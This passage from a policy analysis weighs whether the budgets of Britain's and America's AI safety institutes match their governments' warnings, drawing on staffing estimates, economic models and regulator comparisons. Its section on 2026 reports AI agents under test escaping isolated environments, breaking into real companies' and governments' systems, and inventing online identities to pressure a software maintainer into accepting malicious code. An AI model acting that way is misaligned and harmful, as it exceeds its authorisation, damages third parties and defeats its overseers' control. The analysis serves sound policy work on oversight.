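All the spending ratios compare safety spending with the cost of building and using AI, and there is no obvious reason why the two should rise together. A laboratory can crash-test a car for a tiny fraction of what the manufacturer spent developing it, and that alone does not mean the laboratory is underfunded. A ratio of 1% could be ample for AI too, if testing a model costs that much less than making one.

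IFP's costing partly supports this, even though IFP wants a much larger CAISI. IFP expects that CAISI could use its tests for many years before they needed major updates, and could then move the engineers who built them to other work. It budgets computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. On these assumptions, an evaluation centre mostly needs a few hundred skilled people, while a company building a frontier model also needs vast data centres.

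The denominator is also a problem. If Britain halved its planned spending on building and adopting AI, AISI's ratio would double, but AISI could not test any more models. The danger would hardly change either, because private companies build almost all frontier models. If American technology companies invest $300 billion a year in AI, CAISI's $15 million is 0.005% of that. This figure relates more directly to the source of the risk, but less directly to any choice the government made.

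The reply to this objection is that safety spending should be judged against the possible harm, not the cost of building frontier AI. Governments said at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A family deciding how much to spend on fire safety similarly thinks about what a fire could destroy. If a catastrophe would cost a country hundreds of billions of pounds, even a small reduction in its probability could be worth more than AISI's whole budget.

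Even a terrible harm does not justify spending on work that would not reduce it. Once a family has enough smoke alarms, another adds almost no protection, however valuable the house. So the argument that testing is cheap works only if the institutes already do most of the useful testing and have little else worth buying.

CAISI does not seem to be in that position, since it expects to publish only four reports on frontier models in 2027 unless its budget grows. IFP also describes detecting hidden backdoors as an open research problem, on which CAISI could employ many more people before extra staff stopped being useful. Running an existing test is also slow, because evaluators have to try different tools and set-ups to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check that it did not succeed by brute force or fail because of a faulty question.

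The crash-test comparison also leaves out most of the work of making a dangerous model safe. Engineers already know how to strengthen a car door that fails a test, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model will do what people intend, even after a test has revealed a problem. Finding a solution would take research, as building the model did, and could cost just as much.

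## How much would be enough?

Published estimates of what the United States should spend on AI safety range from $26 million a year to more than $300 billion. The low figures are the cost of staffing one testing centre, while the high ones are estimates of how much a country should give up to avoid extinction. Staffing costs are the better guide to an institute's budget. By that measure, CAISI has about an eighth of the money it needs for the work the US government has given it, while AISI has roughly enough to do the same work.

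### Pricing the tasks

IFP took the jobs that the AI Action Plan and Howard Lutnick's 2025 announcement assign to CAISI and sorted them into four workstreams. After talking to people at leading AI evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at bodies such as AISI, it estimated how many staff each workstream would need.

| Workstream | $ million a year | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | 3.5 | Hiring leading researchers; joint work on interpreting and controlling models |
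| Develop evaluations and standards | 24.6 | Tests for weapons risks and hidden backdoors; standards for secure data centres |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | 13.7 | Regular tests of American and foreign models; studies of how other countries use AI |
| Share findings, shape standards, work with industry | 10.2 | Seats on international standards bodies; shared plans for AI incidents |
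| **Total** | **52.0** | |

IFP estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, a ratio it took from NIST's accounts. At that rate, $52.0 million pays for just under 150 people.

A centre also needs managers and support staff, and IFP allows one for every six to ten technical employees. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With one support worker for every six technical staff, the sum is:

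52.0 × 7/6 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $78.7 million

IFP's own total for a fully equipped CAISI is "up to $84 million". The extra $5 million may be for leadership and other staff beyond that ratio. Computing makes up less than $6 million of the total.

A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year, enough for nearly 60 people on the same assumptions. It could test new models for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set some basic standards. IFP expects that this version could give intelligence agencies little guidance on what to find out about foreign AI projects, and would meet outside groups only twice a year. The president's 2027 budget request would roughly cover it.

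#### What the estimate leaves out

IFP priced the tasks the administration had already chosen, so its total is only as complete as that list. Research on controlling AI falls mainly under the first workstream, which gets $3.5 million, or 7% of the $52.0 million. That is very little for loss of control, which is half of the Bletchley warning. Contracts and grants would come to about $7 million across all subjects, whereas Britain's Alignment Project alone has raised £27 million for alignment research. The total also includes no money for enforcement, because CAISI has no rules to enforce.

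IFP assigns few people to testing models' general abilities, since companies already do this well. This lowers the estimate but leaves the government relying on developers' own results, which an institute is partly meant to avoid. IFP accepts that CAISI should still repeat and review some of those tests.

Using AISI as a benchmark is also a little circular, because its staffing reflects what British ministers were willing to fund. Matching it would not show that either country has enough people.

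Another estimate includes buildings and equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. CAISI+ would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Over the first five years, the total would average $98 million to $210 million a year. Jay Obernolte's withdrawn proposal of $100 million a year is near the bottom of that range.

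The two estimates are fairly close on running costs and differ mainly on whether CAISI needs its own secure computers, which depends on the work it does. A centre that tests models over the internet can rent computing by the hour, but one that holds a company's unreleased model, or classified details of how to build a weapon, has to protect them from foreign spies.

AISI's £60 million, or about $80 million, is close to IFP's figure for an equipped CAISI. With the October money, AISI would average £90 million a year, or about $120 million. Some of its money goes to alignment research and work on crime, so it has less for the tasks on IFP's list. But it pays its staff less than $350,000 each, which makes up some of the difference.

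IFP also points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, and less than the US defence department spends in an hour. These comparisons make it hard to argue that the country cannot afford an equipped CAISI, but they don't show whether the right figure is $84 million, $40 million or $400 million.

### Setting a share

The best-known proposal for spending a fixed share on safety comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal circulated shortly before the Bletchley summit, and *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened.

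They argued mainly that safety research was neglected, citing estimates that it made up only 1% to 3% of AI publications. They also argued that many of the open problems would remain as models improved, because more computing power alone could not solve them. They described a third as "comparable" to what funders spend on making AI more capable. They did not derive the one-third figure from the cost of any programme of work, so it is best read as a statement of priorities.

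A third for safety leaves two thirds for everything else, which is a spending ratio of 50%. Applied to public money, the rule gives these sums:

- United States: 4,191 ÷ 3 = about $1.4 billion a year
- Britain: (525 + 60) ÷ 3 to (840 + 60) ÷ 3 = £195 million to £300 million a year

The American sum, $1.4 billion, is about 17 times what IFP wants for CAISI. Bengio and colleagues had many subjects in mind, including reducing bias, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding how they work inside and defending against AI-enabled attacks. Universities would do most of this research, so the sum is not a proposed budget for CAISI alone. Public money already funds some of it, but the accounts record that spending simply as AI research, so the present share is unknown in both countries.

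"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives no funding figure for the public institutions that oversee AI. It says only that they would need "far greater funding and talent" than almost any current plan would give them.

The proposal was written when GPT-4 was the leading model and the signatories could still say that AI systems had limited autonomy. AI companies now depend so heavily on computing power that newer proposals allocate it instead of money.

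#### Shares of computing power

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. The 20% applied to a fixed stock, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the research in May 2024.

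In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers, and a monthly limit on risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the group's worked example to study who should give up the computing power that safety research needs. Gan starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing power for making models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

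Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety research, shifting more of it early on. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over an 18-month period of rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting estimate. Gan makes clear that these percentages come from an imagined scenario, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger.

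Gan's results on timing and fixed shares probably matter more than the percentages. Early safety research is worth more because it protects against everything that comes later. A fixed share is nearly as good as one chosen with full knowledge of how safety research works, at least among the rules Gan tested. This lends some support to simple rules like the one-third proposal. But a fixed share can do much worse when safety research also makes models more capable.

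That exception is a serious problem in practice. Outsiders can measure how many chips a company uses, but Gan notes that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. A company could meet much of a one-third rule by relabelling work it already does to make products more reliable, and a government department could do the same with its grants.

A fixed share would also tie safety funding to public AI spending rather than to the danger. If Congress halved federal spending on AI research, safety funding would halve too, though the danger would stay much the same.

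### Weighing cost against expected loss

Economists normally decide how much to spend on safety by comparing the cost with the harm prevented. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to the possibility that AI kills everyone.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person should keep spending until one more dollar on safety brings a benefit exactly equal to the pleasure of consuming that dollar:

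u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

On the left, u′(c) is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, x is spending on safety and δ(x) is the probability of extinction at that level of spending, so −δ′(x) is how much the probability falls when spending rises by a dollar. V is the value of the life people would lose in an extinction, and β discounts it slightly because it lies in the future.

Jones rearranges this into a form that is easier to use, where s is the share of income to spend on safety:

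s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a cautious first estimate, Jones sets it at 0.01 and the risk of extinction at 1%. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. So:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

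The best level of spending is then about 1.8% of national income, or more than $500 billion a year for the United States. If the risk were half as large, or spending worked half as well, the best level would also be about half as large.

#### How far the answer moves

That calculation treats effectiveness as fixed. Jones's full model drops this assumption, because each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. It assumes that money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending turns out to be 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years of income, and the remaining risk is:

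0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 = 0.67%

A country would therefore give up nearly a sixth of its income for a decade to reduce its risk of extinction by a third. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
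| A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's income removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5% if spending is much more effective than in the main case, because less money is needed. It also falls if spending is much less effective, because the money then achieves too little to justify spending as much.

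Nobody knows the right assumptions, so Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of national income. It was best to spend at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and nothing in 33.1%. In most of the runs where it was best to spend nothing, the risk was small and money could hardly reduce it.

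Those zeros are weak evidence against an institute budget. Jones's equation assumes that returns change smoothly with spending, so if a year's income achieves little, even the first dollar achieves very little. Real safety work consists of separate projects with different returns. Checking whether a new model helps people make nerve agents costs very little compared with national income, and could be worth doing even if a vast research programme were a waste of money.

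#### The pandemic comparison

Jones compares these sums with the response to Covid-19. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3%, and in response Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income by working, travelling and shopping less. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

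The comparison shows that people will accept heavy losses to reduce a risk of death of this size, but not that 4% was the right amount, as Jones acknowledges. The pandemic was also short, its deaths were visible, and people knew that staying at home would lower their own risk within days. With AI, a government would have to spend for years on research that might not work, to reduce a danger that many voters doubt.

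#### A second model, and a much smaller question

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that society should be willing to pay a very large amount to avoid existential risk. They put it at 10% or more of consumption every year, even using the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. But they compare a future with risky AI to one in which people pay every year forever and are guaranteed the benefits of AI. No government can buy that guarantee, so the 10% is a ceiling on the value of what a government can buy. Their main scenario also assumes that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future unusually valuable.

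Neither model specifies what the money would buy. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, puts one percent of American national income at about $300 billion and notes that Jones does not suggest how to spend it. The column also cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. That estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably misses most of what companies spend on their own safety staff. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, researchers could not usefully absorb $300 billion the following year.

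Jones's method is more helpful when applied to a small budget. Ten years of IFP's equipped CAISI would cost $840 million. About 340 million people live in the United States, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion by the government's own measure. The break-even point is:

$840 million ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = about 1 in 4 million

CAISI would therefore be worth $84 million a year if it reduced the chance of everyone in America dying by one in four million over the decade. That is a small reduction, although nobody can show that a testing centre achieves it. The same reasoning would justify many other projects whose supporters claim a tiny effect on a terrible outcome, so it is best used to check whether a sum is absurdly high, and $84 million a year is not.

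The calculation leaves out lesser catastrophes, such as a pandemic that kills a million people, and the benefit to other countries. An American safety discovery would help protect Britain too. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, and together they are likely to spend less than would be best for them all.

The table gives the American estimates as yearly sums. The larger estimates cover a whole country's safety effort, of which CAISI would be a small part.

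| Estimate | Yearly sum | Multiple of CAISI's $11 million |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited centre | $26 million | 2.4 |
| IFP, equipped centre | $84 million | 7.6 |
| Federation of American Scientists, with set-up costs over five years | $98 million to $210 million | 9 to 19 |
| A third of federal AI research | $1.4 billion | 127 |
| 1% of national income | $300 billion | 27,000 |

### Could an institute use more money?

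An $84 million budget would do little good if CAISI could not use it to hire people. This is a real concern because NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in 2025 and struggled to fill its AI posts.

#### Pay and vetting

Britain has partly got round its civil service pay scales. An AISI job advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, offers up to £145,000 a year, made up of a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance, an exception to the normal rules, accounts for more than half of the maximum pay. That maximum is about $195,000, very close to the top of the ordinary American scale. Leading AI companies can offer several times as much, often including shares.

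AISI's ability to hire depends partly on its budget, because more money would let it offer higher salaries. Paying a hundred technical experts an extra £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year, a sixth of its present budget. The political problem is harder, because ministers would have to defend paying a researcher far more than the prime minister.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead proposes a new laboratory that the Department of Commerce would fund but an outside organisation would run, on the grounds that no existing federal body combines enough flexibility, scale and technical skill. Laboratories of this kind already design America's nuclear weapons, and they can set salaries outside the civil service scale.

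Higher pay does not shorten security checks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and not every job needs vetting. But it tells applicants that ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and that the most thorough vetting usually requires ten. Many of the people who know most about frontier models live in California. One of them could move to London and start work on alignment within months, but might have to wait years to see intelligence about another country's weapons programme.

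#### Access to models

A larger budget cannot get an institute access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, about a week before the company released it, according to dates in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Four days is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design a new one in response to something unexpected. A larger team could do more in four days, but only the developer or a law could extend the testing period.

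Funding may help indirectly, since companies have more reason to cooperate with an institute that finds things they missed. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced it would work with Microsoft to test dangerous abilities and safeguards. One agreement is weak evidence, and Microsoft may have had other reasons, such as wanting good relations with the British government.

#### Are tests getting cheaper?

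Running a test now costs very little. In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Constantin reports that the median successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage, compared with $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and that one attempt cost about $50. All 12 attempts by the newer model would have cost roughly $2,000 in total.

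AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test network with an outside security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If ten specialists worked on it, at an assumed £150,000 a year each, their time alone cost about £625,000, roughly 400 times the cost of those 12 attempts.

The new model then succeeded every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A test that every new model passes can no longer show which is more dangerous, so AISI will have to build another. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the network as one of a series of harder ranges built since April, when a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

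This undermines IFP's assumption that tests will last for many years, on which the $84 million partly depends. If the hardest tests last only months, CAISI would permanently need the engineers who build them and would have to find more staff to run them. Simpler tests, such as checks on whether a model refuses dangerous requests, may last longer.

Cheap evaluations can also mislead, because a model often does better when it can work for longer. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at its cyber ranges. It found that performance was still improving at that limit and expected further gains beyond it. An institute that sets a low limit may therefore report that a model is safer than it is. A criminal group or foreign government might not stop there, so a careful evaluator has to spend about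 as much as a serious attacker would.

Falling prices will save institutes less than they appear to, and the cost of a testing programme will depend mostly on how many good engineers it can keep.

### What other safety regulators cost, and who pays

Governments have long paid for expert oversight of dangerous technologies. Bengio and colleagues name nuclear energy and medicines among the fields where this oversight works, and aviation as a source of good practice. The figures below are rounded and are for the mid-2020s.

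| Regulator | Yearly budget | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A little over $900 million | Mostly fees from reactor operators and other licence holders |
| US Food and Drug Administration | About $7 billion | Taxpayers, and industry fees for nearly half |
| Safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration | About $1.7 billion | Largely taxes on air tickets and fuel, with some general taxation |
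| Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation | About £100 million | Mostly charges to the nuclear industry |

The American nuclear regulator's budget works out to about $10 million for each of the more than 90 commercial reactors it oversees. That is close to CAISI's budget for all the world's frontier models combined. The comparison is rough, because the regulator also oversees nuclear waste and radioactive materials in hospitals. AISI is much closer to its nuclear counterpart. With the October money, its budget averages £90 million a year, not far below that of Britain's nuclear regulator.

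These bodies do much more than AISI or CAISI. They issue licences, send inspectors and can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration also checks food, medical devices and tobacco. It would be unreasonable to expect a testing centre to cost as much as any of them, although a future AI regulator might.

In another way, the comparison understates what safety costs in those industries. A drug company pays for the trials of its own medicine, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the regulator mainly checks the evidence. Bengio and colleagues want frontier AI developers to be similarly required to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a model's risks are acceptable, and governments to employ experts to examine it. A government that took this approach could spend less on designing tests but would need more money for reviewers,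 inspectors and lawyers.

Fees would also reduce the budget's burden on taxpayers. If American technology companies invest $300 billion a year in AI, a 0.03% charge on that investment would pay for IFP's equipped CAISI. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, to pay for safety research. Revenue from such a tax would grow with the industry, while AISI's budget is flat at £60 million.

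A company cannot withhold compulsory fees when it dislikes a result, as it could the gifts that OpenAI and others make to British safety programmes. But a regulator that depends on an industry's fees may come to treat the companies as customers who deserve quick approval, as critics have long said of medicines regulators. A legislature can reduce this danger by fixing the fees in advance and paying them into a common fund, but it first has to give someone the legal power to collect them, which neither AISI nor CAISI has.

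## Does the gap show that governments did not mean what they said?

Small budgets are weak evidence that governments were lying when they warned of catastrophe. They are better evidence that the people who control public money gave the danger little weight, at least until AI models began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026. Britain then promised AISI more money, but by early December Congress had provided nothing extra for CAISI.

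### From small budgets to disbelief

The argument that governments were insincere has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government that believes a catastrophe is possible will pay to reduce the risk, in proportion to how likely and how bad the catastrophe is.
2. The governments that warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI pay little to reduce it.
3. So they do not believe the warning, or they give it little weight.

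Anyone who rejects the conclusion that governments did not mean what they said has to deny either that belief leads to spending or that these governments spend little. It is hard to dispute that the United States spends little, since CAISI's budget is well under 1% of federal spending on AI research. Britain's case is more open to dispute, because its safety funding is between 8% and 31% of its funding for building and adopting AI, depending on what counts as safety.

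The conclusion also combines two accusations. One is that governments are insincere because they do not believe their own warnings. The other is that they believe the warnings but give them little weight, much as smokers may accept that cigarettes kill and keep smoking.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that governments spend according to what they believe. Britain's public register of national risks had listed pandemic influenza among the gravest threats since 2008, yet in 2020 the country was short of protective equipment and tests. Few people concluded from these shortages that ministers had privately thought a pandemic impossible.

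Governments do sometimes pay to prevent remote disasters. The United States spends well over $100 million a year on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, more than ten times what Congress allowed for CAISI in 2026. But astronomers broadly agree on how to estimate the chance of an impact, and they can predict fairly well how many more asteroids a new telescope will find. Experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI, and nobody can say how much a given research programme would reduce it. A government that meant what it said about AI might therefore still fund a telescope more readily than AI safety research.

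How far a small budget should change anyone's opinion depends on how often sincere governments underspend. Suppose that 70% of governments that truly feared a catastrophe would still underfund the response, and that 95% of those that did not fear it would. These percentages are invented. Someone who began with no opinion either way, and then learned that the budget was small, should put the chance of insincerity at:

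0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%

That is only slightly more than the 50% they started with. The budget would be strong evidence only if most sincere governments paid up.

The branch of government that signs a declaration may also not be the one that controls the budget. In the United States, the executive branch signed the Bletchley Declaration, but only Congress can provide money. Congress did not grant President Biden's request for more AI money at NIST in 2025, so in that case the branch that signed the warning did try to fund a response.

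### Did the declarations promise any spending?

The signatories at Bletchley promised cooperation and research but did not commit to spending any particular sum. If that explains the gap, we would expect governments to have set up institutes and attended meetings while spending whatever they found convenient, and this is roughly what happened. Canada chose C$10 million a year, Japan began with ¥380 million, and Britain planned a flat £60 million.

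So most governments did not break their word. But when they warned of catastrophic harm, they were describing a risk as well as introducing some promises. A landlord who tells tenants that the wiring could start a fire has not promised to rewire the building, but the tenants would reasonably object if the landlord then spent only ten pounds on it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out in 2023 that the "particularly strong responsibility" for safety fell on the governments of countries that house the leading developers, as well as on the companies. On that reading, the United States, where most of those developers are, should do more than Britain, but it has spent far less on its institute.

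### New governments, much the same budgets

Most of the leaders who endorsed the early declarations have left office, but their successors' views do not seem to explain the gap. American safety funding did not fall after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, because Congress provided up to $10 million under both presidents.

The language changed. Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Trump described talk of AI risks as a hoax. Yet his administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, well over twice its usual funding. If budgets showed what governments believe, this request would mean that the administration is more worried about AI risks than its president admits.

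A simpler explanation is that CAISI is useful to people who are not worried about a catastrophe. It studies Chinese models, looks for security flaws and helps American companies sell abroad. Any institute could be useful in this way, so a government could give one a large budget without fearing catastrophe. Nor does a small budget prove that a government was lying.

In Britain, the timing fits a change of leader better. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created AISI, and Keir Starmer's Labour government later planned to hold its budget flat. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and the extra £120 million followed three months later. Burnham also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet. In October, Narayan presented this as a sign that Britain takes AI seriously. Letting a minister attend cabinet costs almost nothing, but it takes some of the prime minister's attention,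 which is also scarce. The change of leader cannot be the whole explanation, because the summer's security incidents happened at about the same time.

### Making companies pay

A government can also reduce a risk by making companies deal with it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents at their own expense. If laws like this explain small institute budgets, governments with strong laws should spend less on testing and more on enforcement than governments without them.

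The EU and Britain both fit this pattern. The EU's AI Office has a small safety unit and has been hiring mainly for enforcement, while Britain has no such law and has one of the best-funded testing institutes.

Law cannot explain the gap in the United States, the widest of all, because the country has neither a comparable federal law nor a large institute. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that federal testing of frontier models has been voluntary and has measured what the models can do but has not restricted them. The administration says it has since agreed on a framework for safety testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but it has not published the agreement.

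Without a law, companies also decide who checks their work. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in September 2026 that METR had investigated one of the summer's incidents at OpenAI's invitation. METR could publish some findings, including any about potentially catastrophic risks, but non-disclosure agreements prevented its researchers from discussing other parts of the investigation.

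Even the EU's law may have limited reach. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation is urgent but that Europe will have to follow the American lead. A European regulator can fine an American developer or keep its products out of Europe, but would find it much harder to stop that company from training a dangerous model in Texas.

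Congress might yet choose regulation over a bigger institute. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. Both concerns are about law, and addressing either would take no money from CAISI's budget.

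### Waiting for others while racing ahead

Safety research protects every country, so each government is tempted to let others pay for it, but the temptation should be weaker for large countries. Suppose each country's share of the benefits matches its share of world income, which is about 3% for Britain and about a quarter for the United States. If each government counted only its own country's gains, Britain would pay for a project only if the worldwide benefit was more than 33 times the cost, while the United States would need a benefit of only four times the cost. So if governments are waiting for one another to pay, the United States should pay the most for its size, as the largest member of a military alliance often does.

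As a share of national income, AISI's planned budget for 2026-27 is about 38 times as large as CAISI's. The temptation to wait probably holds back every country's spending, but it cannot explain why the country with the most to gain spends so little. Britain itself also gains influence from AISI. Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an honest broker between competing interests, and a country with a respected laboratory has a better claim to that role.

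The other half of this explanation is stronger. If the rewards of leading in AI go mostly to the leading country, we would expect governments to spend heavily on building and adopting it whatever they think about the risks. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States all spend heavily on both.

American officials are open about this motive. The White House writes on its AI policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will "reap the economic and security rewards". Trump has said that failing to win in AI would put the country "in a very bad position", and the White House has reportedly urged other G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

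British politicians feel the same pressure. In July 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon told the House of Lords that leading companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year and that Britain would spend roughly 0.3% of that, or about £1.5 billion. He asked whether Britain should concentrate on areas where it had an advantage. Computer Weekly reports that the minister, Ruth Anderson, replied that technology would fuel economic growth and that this was a priority. A minister who hears mainly that the country is falling behind has little incentive to move money from computing to testing.

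An international agreement could in principle solve both problems by letting countries share the cost of safety research and slow down together. Narayan has said that no single country can deal with AI's dangers alone, partly because developers release capable models openly. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a compact in 2027, while Britain holds its presidency, but acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. If the White House keeps to its reported position, it will be hard to bring the United States, whose participation matters most, into the compact.

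### Is security part of adoption?

British ministers deny that safety and adoption compete for money. In the February 2025 statement that renamed AISI, Peter Kyle described the government's plan for AI-led growth, then said that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks", according to UK Parliament. HM Treasury reasoned similarly in October 2026, saying the economic benefits would arrive only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-related threats.

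If ministers had acted on this belief, safety money would have grown alongside adoption money or ahead of it, but for most of 2026 it did not. *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and £200 million for adoption. In August it added a competition for start-ups that use AI to improve public services, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). AISI's planned budget stayed at £60 million a year throughout. Some of the hardware money may come from programmes announced earlier. If most of it is new, Britain spends more on building AI than the £525 million to £840 million a year estimated above, and AISI's share is smaller.

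The ministers' theory better explains which risks get attention. A hospital will not buy an AI system that leaks patients' records, so a government that wants hospitals to use AI has a commercial reason to fund cybersecurity. Few customers are put off by the possibility that a model released in 2030 will deceive its developers. A government that funds safety mainly to encourage adoption will therefore tend to neglect loss of control, even if every minister is sincere.

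### What the events of 2026 changed

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public because of its hacking ability |
| Early June | Britain announces £1.3 billion for AI hardware and adoption |
| Late June | A House committee approves a bill to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI |
| July | OpenAI models under test attack an outside company |
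| Late July | Republicans in Congress move to restore funding for the US cyber-defence agency |
| Early August | AISI discloses an incident in its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| 13 October | Two senators ask the White House to expand CAISI |
| 24 October | Britain announces another £120 million for AISI |

In these incidents, companies and institutes were testing AI agents in environments meant to be isolated, and the agents got out or did things outside that nobody had authorised. Some broke into the systems of real companies, organisations and governments. Johnson reports revelations that OpenAI's staff may have failed to notice hundreds of such events, and possibly "tens of thousands", for months. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) describes one case in which an OpenAI agent accessed files on an Australian government statistics portal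 in June and the company told Australian officials only in September. There was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

Government testers had the same problem. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents in an AISI test that tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who ran the project into accepting it.

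#### Britain: six months from Mythos to the money

The British government knew about Mythos early. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. The next large sum of government funding was for hardware, and AISI's budget increase came only in October.

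British governments usually make new spending decisions in spending reviews and autumn Budgets, and the October Budget was the first after Mythos, so that delay does not prove indifference. But ministers announced £1.3 billion in June without a Budget, so they could have done something for AISI sooner if they had thought it urgent.

By October the country had a new prime minister, a summer of AI incidents behind it and a Budget to prepare. Any of these could have led to the increase, but the incidents probably mattered most. Hürriyet Daily News reported that they had put governments under pressure to regulate AI and protect people from it. Burnham told MPs in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since July. There was already an argument for a bigger budget in July, when AISI cautioned in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests,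 UK institute warns* (2026) that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

#### The United States: many requests, no extra money

In Washington, the campaign for a larger CAISI began before the summer. IFP based its argument on Mythos and cited more than a year of earlier warnings. Jay Obernolte also called for more than $20 million a year before OpenAI's models attacked an outside company.

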